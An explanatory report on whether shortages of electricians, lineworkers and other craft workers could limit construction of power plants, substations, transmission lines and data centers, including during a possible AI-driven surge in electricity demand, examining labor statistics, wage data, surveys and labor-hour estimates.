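# Skilled electrical labor as a constraint on building power infrastructure

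## What jobs go into building power infrastructure?

Power infrastructure is the equipment that generates electricity and carries it to the people who use it: power plants, substations, transmission lines and the heavy wiring inside large customers' buildings. Factories make most of the parts, but workers have to assemble them on site. Builders call this on-site work field labor. Craft workers, meaning construction workers in skilled trades such as electricians, pipefitters, welders and ironworkers, do most of it. Many train for years before they may work alone, so a country that suddenly wanted far more power plants could run short of workers even if it had the money, land and machines to build them.

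### From cleared ground to a live line

Suppose a developer builds a gas plant in open country, a substation beside it, and a dozen miles of transmission line to a new data center that is already connected to the local utility's grid. Real projects have the same parts. In the Federal Register (2024), the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, set out a plan to replace its Kingston coal plant with facilities including a gas plant, a new switchyard and new transmission lines.

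The developer hires an EPC contractor to handle engineering, procurement and construction for the whole project. The contractor may hand much of the site work to specialist subcontractors. Other builders keep that work in house. Kokosing Industrial, for example, advertises in *On-Time Delivery of CCGT Facilities* that its own workforce does everything from earthworks to start-up.

Civil crews come first. They include equipment operators, laborers, carpenters who build the forms for concrete, and ironworkers who place the reinforcing steel. They clear the trees, strip the topsoil, level the ground, drive piles where the soil is weak, and pour the foundations. Some of the plant's pipes and conduit (the tubing that protects electrical cable) also go into the ground at this stage, as the New England Real Estate Journal reported of a gas plant at Salem, Massachusetts. Electricians therefore start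 work long before there is anything to wire, and any conduit they miss has to be added later by breaking up concrete.

The plant itself is a combined-cycle plant, in which gas turbines burn fuel to spin generators, and their hot exhaust boils water in a heat recovery steam generator to drive a steam turbine. PCL's *Luna Energy Facility 600 MW Combined Cycle Power Plant* describes a plant with two gas turbines, two heat recovery steam generators and one steam turbine, where PCL's crews installed roughly 80,000 feet (15 miles) of pipe. Crane operators and riggers set the big machines on their foundations. Millwrights align the rotating shafts, and boilermakers assemble the steam generators. Pipefitters measure, cut and position the pipe, and welders join it. The joints hold steam or gas under pressure, so inspectors check the welds and send bad ones back. Turbomachinery International (2026)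 reported that when The Industrial Company won the contract for a new gas plant in Georgia, it announced that it would recruit boilermakers, pipefitters and electricians.

Electricians then connect the machines. In *Steady as She Goes*, by the trade journalist DeGrane (2026), a contractor who does this work lists the usual tasks on a gas turbine job: building underground duct banks (conduits encased in concrete), running cable, setting equipment in place, making terminations (finishing the cable ends where they meet a machine), and installing switchgear. Switchgear is the set of cabinets holding the circuit breakers, switches and controls that operators use to connect a circuit, cut it off or protect it from damage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* lists the trade's general duties: reading technical diagrams, installing wiring and control systems, inspecting transformers and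 breakers, and tracing faults with test instruments, all in line with the National Electrical Code.

How an electrician works depends heavily on voltage, the electrical pressure that drives a current. In one common American scheme, low voltage is anything up to 1,000 volts, medium is from there to 100 kilovolts (kV, thousands of volts), high is from 100 to 230 kV, and extra-high is anything above that. The generators in the example produce medium voltage. A transformer raises it to 161 kV for transmission, because a line at higher voltage carries the same power with less current and loses less of it as heat. At the data center, other transformers lower the voltage in steps. Being good at wiring offices at low voltage doesn't mean an electrician knows how to finish a medium-voltage cable, where a small flaw in the insulation can cause an explosion.

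Who may do electrical work depends partly on rank. An apprentice is a paid trainee who learns on the job under experienced workers and also takes classes. A journey-level worker has finished the apprenticeship and may work without supervision. Electricians also need a government license to work unsupervised, and most states require them to pass a test to get one. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, lineworkers also reach journey level through an apprenticeship, but certification in their trade is voluntary. They usually need a commercial driver's license because the job involves heavy trucks.

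The substation next to the plant, often called the switchyard, is a fenced yard where transformers change the voltage and circuit breakers connect or disconnect lines. According to TVA's *Environmental Impact Statement* for a 500-kV substation in Tennessee, crews clear and grade the site, prepare foundations, lay gravel and put up a fence. The major equipment consists of transformers, breakers, steel supports, a switch house for the controls, and the bus, which Snohomish PUD's glossary, *Appendix II*, defines as the group of conductors, usually rigid, that joins two or more circuits. Concrete basins around the oil-filled transformers catch leaks. A breaker must put out the arc that forms when it interrupts a current. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, describes a type that uses compressed air to do this, while TVA chose breakers insulated with sulfur hexafluoride, a heavy gas. Civil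 crews, ironworkers, electricians and lineworkers all help build substations, and the division of work among them varies by employer.

Lineworkers build and repair power lines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats them as a separate occupation from electricians. Clearing crews open a strip of land, called the right-of-way, and build temporary roads along it. For a 161-kV line, TVA plans to use steel poles. Most will be set in drilled holes with a depth of a tenth of the pole's length plus two feet, so a 100-foot pole goes twelve feet down. Lineworkers hang insulators from the crossarms, with a pulley on each. They pull a light rope from pole to pole through the pulleys, tie the conductor (the wire that will carry the current) to the end of the rope, and pull it through. Then they adjust the tension until the wire hangs at the right height, which is called sagging, and clamp it to the insulators.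 Where trucks cannot reach, a helicopter may carry people and material or pull the rope.

A new transmission line also creates work far from its route. For a line in western Tennessee, TVA planned new electrical equipment at an existing substation, telecommunications connections at several other sites, and updated displays at its control centers in Chattanooga. At the data center, another group of electricians installs transformers, switchgear, backup generators, batteries and the cabling to the computers. They come from much the same pool as those at the plant.

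Relay technicians make sure that all this equipment will shut itself off when something goes wrong, because it is dangerous until somebody has shown that it will. A protective relay is a device that detects an electrical fault, such as a tree touching a line, and signals the circuit breakers to open. Relay technicians load the settings, feed the relay artificial fault signals and confirm that the right breaker trips. Utilities build this protection in layers. Snohomish PUD, for example, lists a relay used only as a backup if a breaker fails to clear a fault. The plan for a gas plant's 161-kV switchyard in TVA's *Cheatham County Generation Site EIS Scoping Report* includes relaying, fault recorders and duplicate metering.

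Commissioning engineers run the tests that prove a plant's installed equipment is safe and works as designed, before and during its first use. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on the development and commissioning of new combined cycle gas turbine* (2019) describes a sequence that starts with each instrument and component, moves on to the systems they form, and ends with the full plant in operation, when the owner can take over. Before this sequence starts, the builders do their own preparatory checks. *Introduction* (2017), a chapter on commissioning combined-cycle plants, reports that delays in these checks have held up a number of projects because the checks lie on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that sets a project's earliest possible finish date. A contractor who skips the chemical cleaning of the steam system to save time may damage the equipment or finish later than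 if he had done it.

Energization is the first connection of new equipment to a live power source. In the example, the utility's operators close a breaker at the data center's end, which energizes the new line and brings grid power to the plant. The commissioning team uses that power to run pumps and controls. The team then fires the turbines, synchronizes the generators with the grid and sends power back along the line.

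### Takeoff and the demand for electricity

A single power project does not strain the supply of skilled electrical workers, but hundreds at once could. This concern becomes acute in a takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The pace of AI research, which now depends largely on how many capable people work on it, would then depend more on how many copies of an AI system could run at once. Each copy needs computer chips, and the chips need electricity to run and to keep cool. A company that could speed up its research directly by adding chips would have a strong motive to buy all it could get. Better AI systems would also attract more paying customers, whose use draws power as well.

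Demand for power may not rise in step with AI progress. AI systems might find ways to do the same computation with far less energy, and the early part of a takeoff could run on existing data centers. But people tend to use more computation when it takes less energy, and it would be odd for AI developers to leave new capacity unbuilt just when it had become most valuable to them. Some people also expect an industrial explosion, in which AI-run industry grows physical output at an accelerating rate as machines build more machines. Factories would then compete with data centers for power.

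AI could increase demand for electricians even without a takeoff, though by less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already expects AI and data centers to add to electricity demand over the coming decade, creating work for electricians who connect new power sources to the grid.

### What people mean by a shortage

A line contractor told DeGrane, "There's more work than labor to get it done." Contractors often say this, and they may mean several different things.

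A "shortage" may mean vacancies that stay open, as when an employer advertises for journey-level lineworkers at the going wage and nobody suitable applies. This is the most direct sense of the word, but the wage offered may be part of the problem. These vacancies are also easy to confuse with the "openings" in official projections. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected yearly openings for electricians include the jobs of people who retire or change occupation, most of which employers may fill without difficulty.

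If employers want more electricians than there are, they should bid against one another, and electricians' wages should rise faster than other people's. EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, has charted wage rates for welders in the Southeast and compared the number of pipefitters available with the number that projects require. But wage figures can understate a shortage. A union contract may fix hourly rates for years while employers compete through overtime and travel allowances. And if a trade takes on many apprentices, who earn less, its median wage can stay flat even though every worker in it gets a raise.

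Developers and utilities care most about whether projects finish late, but delays are a poor guide to the labor market because so many other things cause them. TVA rejected two ways of strengthening the grid in Middle Tennessee partly because they would have finished one or two years after the date it needed. They would have been late because TVA could take the existing lines out of service for upgrades only in spring and fall, and only a few at a time, and more lineworkers would not have changed those limits.

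The contractor who complained to DeGrane of too little labor also said his firm now finishes some substation projects in about half the time they used to take, because owners will pay more for speed and his engineers plan the construction during design and purchasing. The best-funded projects can therefore finish early even when labor is short, and the delays probably fall on customers who paid less.

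### How labor supply responds to pay

Whether a shortage lasts depends on how many more people are willing to do the work when pay rises. Economists measure this with the elasticity of labor supply, which is the percentage change in the amount of labor offered divided by the percentage change in the wage that caused it.

In a made-up example, a region has 1,000 electricians who earn $40 an hour, and their pay rises 10 percent, to $44, while other wages stay the same. If there are 1,020 electricians a year later, supply has grown by 2 percent, and the one-year elasticity is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. If electricians keep that raise relative to other workers and there are 1,150 of them after ten years, the ten-year elasticity is 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5.

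Suppose builders now want 1,300 electricians, 30 percent more than at the start. If they can wait ten years, they need to raise wages by 30 ÷ 1.5 = 20 percent, to $48 an hour. If they want them within a year, the raise is 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 percent, to $100 an hour, though this estimate is rough for so large a change. Some data center owners might pay that, but most of the electricians they hired would come from work on hospitals, housing and other people's power lines.

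Higher wages add little electrical labor within a year because few additional people are already trained. Electricians can work more overtime or put off retirement, and some who left the trade will come back, but a newcomer drawn by the raise will still be an apprentice for several years. Over ten years, whole classes of apprentices finish, and training programs have time to find instructors and add places. The ten-year response also depends on expectations, because someone choosing a trade at nineteen cares about the wage at twenty-five and later, and may well doubt that a construction boom will last that long.

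The elasticity of labor supply also depends on whether it is measured for one project or for the whole country. A single project can often hire quickly by taking workers from elsewhere. *Panda Power Constructing Large Combined Cycle Powerplants*, in the construction magazine ENR, reported that gas plants in Pennsylvania found workers more easily because the local shale-gas boom was winding down and the skilled workers it had drawn to the area welcomed the jobs. Supply was fairly elastic for those plants, but their hiring added no workers to the national supply, and projects can hire this way only while another industry is letting people go.

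A takeoff would strain both of these weak points because it would raise demand in many places at once and leave little time for training. Electricians who reach journey level two years into a takeoff will have started their apprenticeships before the takeoff began.

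## How many electricians and lineworkers are there, and is there a shortage?

The United States has a little under a million electricians and lineworkers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 821,000 electrician jobs in 2025 and about 127,400 lineworker jobs in 2024. Employers seem to struggle to find experienced electricians who can do industrial work and will travel for it. The case for a general shortage is weaker, and several of the most quoted numbers don't measure a shortage.

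### Where they work

About two thirds of electricians work for electrical contractors and other wiring firms, which wire houses, shops and hospitals as well as power plants. Another 7 percent are self-employed, often in home building, and factories employ 6 percent. The official count makes no distinction between an electrician who can finish a medium-voltage cable and one who has only ever wired houses, so 821,000 is an upper limit on a pool whose useful part may be much smaller. (Relay technicians fall under a different occupation.)

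The employer matters even more for lineworkers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, utilities employ 48 percent of them and local governments 10 percent, while firms that build utility systems employ 30 percent and specialty trade contractors 6 percent. So only about 46,000 lineworkers work for the kinds of firms a developer would normally hire to build a new line.

Those firms can't easily recruit from the utilities. In May 2024 the median lineworker earned $102,050 at a utility and $74,550 at a utility construction firm. Contractors may employ more apprentices, which would explain part of the gap, but they would probably still have to offer far more than they usually pay to hire an experienced lineworker away from a steady utility job. The median electrician in May 2025 earned $61,570 at an electrical contractor and about a fifth more, $74,550, in manufacturing, so contractors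 who find no applicants at the going rate may be losing them to factories.

### Openings and missing workers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that electrician jobs will grow by 75,900, or 9 percent, to 896,900 in 2035. It also projects about 72,700 openings a year, or 727,000 over ten years, which is nearly ten times the growth in jobs.

In an average year, employers would add about 7,600 electrician jobs, and the other 65,000 or so openings would be to replace workers who leave. Most lineworker openings would also be for replacements, with 8,400 more jobs projected over the decade from 2024 to 2034 but 10,700 openings a year.

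The claim that the country is "missing 81,000 electricians a year" comes from a misreading of this statistic. In its previous edition, the Bureau projected about 81,000 openings a year for electricians, and people who repeated the number took openings to mean jobs that would go unfilled. The Bureau's projection is about a tenth lower in the new edition, but that does not mean that a shortage shrank by a tenth.

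The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections cannot settle whether there will be a shortage. *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that the economy will be at full employment in 2035, with labor supply and demand in balance, so it does not project an overall shortage or surplus. It also assumes that technology will improve at its historical pace, and warns that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology improved much faster. The 9 percent growth figure is therefore a poor guide to a takeoff.

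The Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association of construction firms, estimates that construction needs 349,000 additional workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. Its economists forecast construction spending, use the past relationship between spending and jobs to estimate how many workers that spending will require, and allow for the workers they expect to leave. The estimate covers all of construction, including roofers, painters and road crews, so only part of it concerns electricians. It also depends on the spending forecast, so if high interest rates held back home building, the estimated need could fall even while data centers kept hiring as many electricians as they could find.

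The association's chief economist, Anirban Basu, told EnergyNow (2026) that he expects demand to exceed the official projections and that any sector that needs skilled electricians will struggle to stay fully staffed. He may well be right about demand, since the Bureau adjusts its projections for AI only where it has convincing evidence of a change. But he is forecasting how many workers builders will want, and nobody has yet shown how many of those jobs would stay unfilled if pay rose.

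### The age of the workforce

People who warn of a shortage often say that one in three electricians is between 50 and 70 years old. Federal survey data on construction workers make that figure plausible. In 2020, 21.8 percent of construction workers were 45 to 54, 17.2 percent were 55 to 64, and 5.5 percent were 65 or older, according to *Electric Utility Workforce Development and Decarbonization*, a white paper for EPRI (Groves, Gentile and Li, 2022). If half of those aged 45 to 54 were at least 50, and most of those 65 or older were no older than 70, just under a third of construction workers were between 50 and 70.

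But a stable trade would also have a third of its workers over 50 if their ages were spread evenly between 20 and 65. Those workers would retire gradually over the next fifteen years as younger people replaced them.

A more alarming claim, usually credited to the National Center for Construction Education and Research, is that 41 percent of construction workers will retire by 2031. Groves and colleagues estimate that at most 29 percent of all construction workers will retire over ten years. They assumed an average retirement age of 62, and 29 percent of construction workers were 52 or older in 2020. Reaching 41 percent would require counting nearly everyone over 46, which implies an average retirement age of about 57.

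The 41 percent figure does come close to their estimate for a select group of highly skilled industrial trades. Using payroll records from contractors and labor providers, they expected 40 percent of workers in those trades to retire within ten years. These workers are older than construction workers in general and retire earlier, at 59 on average. So the claim is wrong for construction as a whole, but it may be roughly right for the people who build power plants.

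Even the 29 percent is only modestly higher than would be expected in a stable workforce. If a career runs from age 20 to 62, it lasts 42 years, so about 24 percent of workers would retire in any ten years. Groves and colleagues give the same figure for 2011, and the share has risen since then.

The claim that the average lineworker is 52 is hard to believe. It would take three 62-year-olds to offset each 22-year-old apprentice. The median construction worker in 2020 was 42.9 years old, almost the same as the median for all workers, and it would be surprising if lineworkers, who climb poles, were nine years older. Some utilities may have crews that old, but the figure deserves no weight as a national average without a national survey to support it.

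Comparisons of old workers with young ones also mislead, because they leave out the many people who enter the skilled trades after 25, often from another job. Power Magazine's *Bridging the Gap* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that energy industries in advanced economies have 2.4 workers nearing retirement for every one under 25. American construction had the same ratio in 2020, if "nearing retirement" means 55 or older.

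The age data do show one worrying gap, among mid-career workers. In 2006, 13.2 percent of construction workers were under 25. By 2010, after the housing crash, that had fallen to 8.6 percent, and in 2020 it was still only 9.4 percent. Someone who started at 21 in 2010 would be 37 now and might be running a crew. Some of the experienced people contractors say they can't find in 2026 are missing because nobody hired them fifteen years ago, and higher pay can't bring them back quickly.

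### The evidence from pay

Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for median annual pay through May 2025 show no sign that employers nationwide were bidding up electricians' wages.

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $62,350 | $63,190 | 1.3% |
| Lineworkers | $92,560 | $95,320 | 3.0% |
| All occupations | $49,500 | $50,980 | 3.0% |

Lineworkers' median pay rose at the same rate as other workers', and electricians' rose less than half as fast. This is strong evidence against a general national shortage, which would be expected to push their pay up faster than other workers'.

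An influx of apprentices could explain some of the 1.7-percentage-point gap between electricians and other workers. If 10,000 extra apprentices joined the trade, all earning less than the median, the midpoint would move down by 5,000 places in a pay ranking of more than 800,000 people. Judging by the spread of pay between the lowest-paid tenth of electricians and the middle, that would lower the median by about $300, or half a percent, which is less than a third of the gap.

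A median also shows little about pay changes in a small, well-paid group. At the largest data center sites, such as the campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, electricians reportedly earn at least double the usual pay. If 20,000 electricians doubled their pay by moving to such sites, the national median would barely move, because they would make up only about 2 percent of the trade and most of them would probably have been above the median already. Employers could therefore be bidding up pay for a few thousand industrial electricians while the official median for the whole trade stayed flat.

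An electrician's weekly pay can double without a rise in the hourly wage. At the national median of $30.38 an hour, a 40-hour week pays about $1,215. A 60-hour week at the same rate, with time and a half after the first 40 hours, pays about $2,127. A living allowance of $100 a day for six days brings the total to $2,727, more than twice the pay for the 40-hour week. The official wage survey excludes overtime pay, so that part of the increase would not appear in its figures.

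Overtime gets more work out of each electrician, at least until fatigue sets in, but the allowance only moves people to Abilene from elsewhere (Texas has license agreements with some other states). High pay at Abilene is therefore good evidence that skilled workers are scarce there, but much weaker evidence of a national shortage.

### What employers report

The Department of Energy's 2025 US Energy and Employment Report surveyed employers on how hard it was to hire in 2024. Of construction employers who work on transmission, distribution and storage, 89 percent reported at least some difficulty, according to Power Magazine. EnergyNow reported that 59 percent of utilities had difficulty hiring lineworkers.

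A firm could truthfully report "at least some difficulty" even if it filled every post after a second round of advertising. Groves and colleagues also note that surveys by contractors' associations have consistently found shortages of skilled workers for three to four decades. If employers report shortages in both booms and busts, their reporting one in any given year doesn't show that the year was unusual.

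The 2026 edition is more informative because employers had trouble hiring even though total energy employment fell by about 86,000 jobs in 2025. MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew* reported that employers had particular trouble finding electrically skilled workers and people for construction, installation and repair. They were competing with data centers and advanced manufacturers for many of the same people. Because these hiring problems persisted while the energy workforce shrank, they suggest a shortage of particular skills rather than a tight labor market in general.

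The Department of Energy's *President Trump’s Energy Dominance Agenda is Delivering for American Energy Workers* reports that electric transmission and distribution still gained 17,900 jobs, or 2 percent. Construction firms and training programs registered about 112,000 new apprentices, up from 103,000 in 2024. Employers who report difficulty may mean only that hiring takes longer and costs more than it used to.

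The survey also rests on relatively few full responses. Interviewers made more than 745,000 calls between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the appendix of the Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026). About 41,800 establishments took part, and about 4,500 of them gave full responses. Those 4,500 are spread over five sectors that include car parts and home insulation, so few of them may be transmission contractors, and the margin of error grows as the sample is divided into smaller groups.

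A trade magazine's survey of electrical contractors had similar results. Electrical Contractor (2026) found that 73 percent of firms with more than ten employees had difficulty finding skilled workers, and 35 percent had trouble keeping them. Yet revenues fell in almost every size category, and the share of firms with less than $1 million in sales rose from 42 to 49 percent. The lack of workers may have lost these firms business, or contractors may complain about hiring even when work is slack. Big projects may also be drawing the best electricians away from ordinary contractors, leaving them short of both workers and sales. The survey data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but none of them implies that every electrical contractor is turning work away.

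### What EPRI found

EPRI's *Evaluating the Potential Impact of Higher Construction Craft Labor Costs* estimated the availability and cost of craft workers in 15 regions through 2028. It found temporary shortages in some regions rather than a single national shortage. It projected that these shortages would not push labor costs, including living allowances, up much faster than inflation, and that the increases would not drastically raise the cost of a combined-cycle gas plant.

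This is less surprising given that wages are only part of what a plant costs. If craft labor were, for illustration, a fifth of the total, a 25 percent raise for every worker on site would add 5 percent to the plant's cost, an increase many owners could accept.

However, the estimate leaves out the costs of lower productivity, disrupted schedules, accidents and financing, which might be where a shortage hurts most. EPRI suggested that future work could add them. Groves and colleagues cite research by the Construction Industry Institute, which found that on projects with moderate to severe difficulty finding craft workers, costs rose by an average of 17.3 percent and schedules by 22.5 percent. Projects with no difficulty came in 6.2 percent cheaper than planned and 6.4 percent late. Some of this difference may reflect poor management, which can both drive workers away and delay a project.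 But even if only half of it comes from the shortage itself, the delay would worry an owner more than the wage bill.

Groves and colleagues also found large differences between regions. They divided the number of full-time workers construction would need by the number available, so a ratio above one means a shortage. In the first year of their forecast, the ratio for electricians was above one in 10 of 16 regions, and it ranged from 0.61 in the Pacific region to 2.10 in the Southeast.

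How alarming this is depends on whom they counted as available. They left out workers in home building and, of the rest, included only those in the top quarter of their trade by pay, assuming that high pay reflects the skill industrial work requires. They also started from employment in 2020, when the pandemic had put many people out of work. This gave about 820,000 workers across the 20 trades, compared with 1.49 million in 2012. They acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound.

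Some of the resulting ratios are implausibly high. In one Midwestern region, projects would need 144 pile drivers for every one available. Projects evidently find workers this method doesn't count. By the same measure, the Southeast had too few pipefitters for years, yet builders there kept working, probably by bringing in workers from other regions, raising pay and using factory-built sections of plant. A ratio of two for electricians may therefore mean expensive recruiting and some less experienced crews, but it doesn't mean that half the work will go undone.

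For lineworkers, the ratios may instead be too low. They were 0.51 or less in every region, which suggests a large surplus, but Groves and colleagues warn that about two thirds of line installers work outside construction, mostly for utilities and telecommunications companies, and are unlikely to leave those jobs. If the ratios count these people as available, excluding them would cut the supply to about a third and turn the surplus into a shortage in eight of the 16 regions.

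A later EPRI study, *Outlooks to Foundations*, is gloomier. It examined whether the country had enough craft workers to build a hydrogen industry, and concluded that there were too few for the projects already expected, even without counting hydrogen plants. *Visual Synopsis*, Gorgian and Knipping's summary of the study, lists "Limited Wage Responsiveness" among the main findings, meaning that higher pay attracts few extra workers.

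Groves and colleagues cite typical estimates of 0.2 to 0.3 for the elasticity of labor supply among American workers, and one of them estimated 0.2 or slightly more for 14 skilled trades, using data with many gaps. If the country halves its greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, they project a shortfall of at least 20 percent of the skilled workforce that year. Closing a 20 percent gap through pay alone would require wages to rise by 67 percent with an elasticity of 0.3, or by 100 percent with an elasticity of 0.2. The higher figure is close to the increase electricians reportedly get at Abilene.

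These elasticities suit a horizon of a year or two better than a decade, because the general estimates mostly describe how much more people work when their pay rises, not how many enter a trade.

If workers are scarce and higher pay attracts few more of them, wages should be rising steeply, but the official figures don't show this. EPRI thinks the figures probably understate wage growth, because the government collects the data infrequently and the industry is fragmented, while owners and workers renegotiate pay quickly. The figures could therefore miss a year of rapid raises at large industrial sites, but they are less likely to miss a steep rise for 821,000 people. More likely, the scarcity up to May 2025 was confined to certain skills and places.

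### The boom of 2026

Construction has sped up since then. EPRI's most reassuring conclusion, that shortages would be regional and temporary, is less likely to hold when data centers, gas plants, transmission lines and factories all need electricians in many regions at once.

Job losses in solar and wind will relieve the shortage only a little. Groves and colleagues expected much of this decade's demand to come from solar and wind farms, but solar generation lost about 11,100 jobs in 2025 and wind about 2,700, MyChesCo reported. Some of those workers are electricians who could move to data centers or substations, but many are not electricians, and solar's entire loss is smaller than the 17,900 jobs the grid gained that year.

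EPRI's finding that higher wages barely change the cost of a plant should hold up better, but in a boom it also means that other employers can be outbid. When wages are a small part of the bill and every month of delay is expensive, a plant's owner can keep raising its pay offer long after a school district or rural utility has stopped competing for the same workers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' pay data for May 2026 will be a better test once published. If electricians' median pay has risen faster than other workers', the shortage has probably spread from the big industrial sites to the rest of the trade.

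## How much field labor does a power project need?

The number of workers it takes to build power infrastructure depends on how much a country builds, how many hours of field labor each unit takes, and how many hours a worker puts in each year:

workers needed = capacity built per year × labor intensity ÷ hours per worker-year

Labor intensity is the number of field labor hours needed per unit built, such as hours per kilowatt of a power plant or per mile of line. Suppose a country builds 50 gigawatts (50 million kilowatts) of power plants a year, and each kilowatt takes 4 hours. The work comes to 200 million hours a year. If a full-time worker works 2,000 hours a year, the country needs 100,000 workers.

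### Hours per kilowatt

Labor intensity is hard to find because cost studies often report dollars, while the formula uses hours. A power plant cost study by EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, combines materials and labor for civil and structural work into a single sum. EPRI's *Natural Gas Combined Cycle Cost and Performance Study* separates labor from equipment, but reports it as a cost.

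The U.S. Department of Labor and U.S. Department of Energy's *Projections of Cost, Duration, and On-Site Manual Labor Requirements* (1979) forecasts the hours of on-site labor needed to build power plants, based heavily on a survey of utilities. A 900-megawatt (MW) nuclear unit started in the South in 1979 would take 15.1 hours per kilowatt, and a 300-MW gas-fired unit started outside the South in 1985 would take 7.9. Larger units took less labor per kilowatt, and so did units in the South.

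These hours are spread over the whole project, so the formula works only when applied to the capacity a country finishes each year, not to all the capacity under way. In 1979 utilities had 252 GW under construction or planned, and the two departments estimated that the work took 200,330 worker-years. At 2,000 hours per worker-year, that is only 1.6 hours per kilowatt for the year. Nuclear units were taking more than eight years to build, so this is roughly consistent with a total of 15 hours per kilowatt.

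The 7.9 hours is probably too high for a modern gas plant. In 1979 a gas-fired plant usually meant a large boiler and a steam turbine, while a combined-cycle plant gets most of its power from gas turbines largely assembled in factories. Scott (2026), in *4.4-Gigawatt Position On U.S. Gas Power Takes Shape*, reported more than 2,000 skilled tradespeople at work on a gas plant in Pennsylvania, which allows a rough check. Over three years, the plant would take 2.7 hours per kilowatt if the crew averaged 2,000 and 5.5 if it averaged 4,000.

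Estimating labor from cost gives a similar answer. Saul reports in *Cost to Build a Natural Gas-Fired Power Plant Surges 66%, BNEF Says* that the average combined-cycle plant cost $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025. If craft labor is a fifth of that and costs the owner $100 an hour, including benefits, allowances and supervision, the plant takes 4.3 hours of craft labor per kilowatt. The 4 hours in the opening example is therefore a reasonable guess for gas, though it could easily be off by half.

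The table adds other kinds of project. The rows for solar, batteries, lines and substations use working assumptions about crew size rather than measurements, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two.

| Project | Field labor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 3–6 hours per kilowatt | The two estimates above |
| Nuclear plant | 15 hours per kilowatt | U.S. Department of Labor and U.S. Department of Energy, for 1979 |
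| Solar farm | 3 hours per kilowatt | Assumes 300 workers build 200 MW in a year |
| Battery | 1 hour per kilowatt | Assumes 30 workers build 60 MW in a year |
| High-voltage line | 6,000 hours per mile | Assumes 60 workers build 20 miles in a year |
| Substation | 60,000 hours each | Assumes 30 workers take a year |
| Data center, electricians only | 9,000–14,000 hours per megawatt | Estimated below from construction cost |

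Batteries probably take the least labor per kilowatt because so much of the work is done in factories. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, modeled a 60-MW battery as 48 containers, which field crews would have to set on foundations and connect. Nuclear plants take the most labor. Even for a new 1.2-GW project of small reactors near Toronto, only about 10 percent of the cost so far is for factory production (Howland, 2026, *GE Vernova sees 5-10 year window for getting SMR costs down*). Labor hours from Vogtle, the recent reactor project in Georgia, are a better guide to nuclear labor today than a 1979 forecast.

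A kilowatt of solar is also worth less to a data center than a kilowatt of gas. A solar farm in a sunny place averages perhaps a quarter of its rated output, so three hours of labor per rated kilowatt is 12 hours per kilowatt of average output, not counting the labor to install batteries for the night. So solar may be quick to build, but it probably doesn't save labor.

### Electricians in plants and data centers

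Electricians work only some of these hours. The U.S. Departments of Labor and Energy forecast that electricians would do 15 percent of the on-site work on power plants from 1979 to 1983, and pipefitters 22 percent. At that share, a gas plant that takes 4 hours of labor per kilowatt needs about 0.6 hours of electricians' time per kilowatt.

Data centers seem to take far more. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the electricians' union, puts electrical work at 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building one. But that can't all be pay for electricians. Suppose a data center costs $10 million per megawatt to build, not counting the computers. If the entire electrical share went to electricians at $100 an hour, they would work 45,000 to 70,000 hours per megawatt. A 1-GW campus built in two years would then have 11,000 to 17,500 electricians on site throughout.

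The percentage makes more sense if it covers the price of the whole electrical contract, including transformers, switchgear, backup generators, batteries, cable and the contractor's profit. If labor is a fifth of that price, electricians work 9,000 to 14,000 hours per megawatt, and the same campus needs 2,250 to 3,500 electricians.

By this estimate, the data center still needs 9 to 14 hours of electricians' work per kilowatt, at least 15 times as much as the gas plant that supplies its power. The estimate depends on a guess about labor's share of the contract, but even if the true share were a third as large, the data center would need about five times as many hours as the plant. A shortage of electricians could therefore delay data centers more than power plants.

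### What extra workers can speed up

Some tasks go faster with more people. On a transmission line, crews can drill holes and set poles at dozens of places at once. Stringing the wire is harder to divide because a crew has to do a whole section at a time, but separate crews can string separate sections. In a data center, electricians can run conduit and terminate cables in many rooms at the same time, though only one or two fit in front of a cabinet.

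Other tasks take about as long no matter how many people are on site. Concrete has to cure before it can carry a turbine. Upgrades to existing lines may have to wait for spring or fall, as at TVA. Commissioning steps have to be done in order, and operators can't energize a plant until the protective relays have passed their tests.

A simple formula shows how much this matters:

project time = sequential time + divisible time ÷ crew multiple

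Suppose a plant takes 36 months to build, with 12 months of sequential work and 24 months of work that more people could share. Doubling the crew shortens the project to 12 + 24 ÷ 2 = 24 months, not 18. A crew ten times as large would still need 14.4 months.

Sequential tasks set a minimum time for each project, but they don't limit how many projects a country can build at once. Concrete can cure at a hundred sites at the same time, for example. The supply of workers does limit that number, so a country with plenty of labor but slow commissioning would still finish many plants each year, though each would take longer to complete.

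### Overtime and crowding

An employer that can't find more workers can ask the ones it has to work longer hours. If everyone in the opening example worked 60 hours a week instead of 40, each would put in 3,000 hours a year and the country would need about 67,000 workers rather than 100,000.

This holds only if workers get as much done in each hour. If fatigue cut their hourly output by 15 percent, labor intensity would rise from 4 hours to 4.7, and the country would need about 78,000 workers. If it cut their output by a third, employers would pay more for a 60-hour week and get no more work than in a 40-hour week. Long weeks therefore make most sense for short periods near the end of a job.

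Crowding has a similar effect. When a manager doubles the crew, electricians wait for pipefitters to move, workers queue for the crane, and each supervisor has more work to check. If each worker's output fell by 15 percent, the doubled crew in the 36-month example would finish in about 26 months instead of 24, and the divisible part of the job would use 18 percent more hours. The owner of a valuable data center might gladly accept that, but the extra hours would be unavailable to other projects.

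Insurers, contractors and owners interviewed for an article in the trade magazine POWER blamed delays in combined-cycle gas projects mainly on poor labor productivity and quality, and not only among craft workers on site. They were explaining losses, so they were probably thinking of the worst projects.

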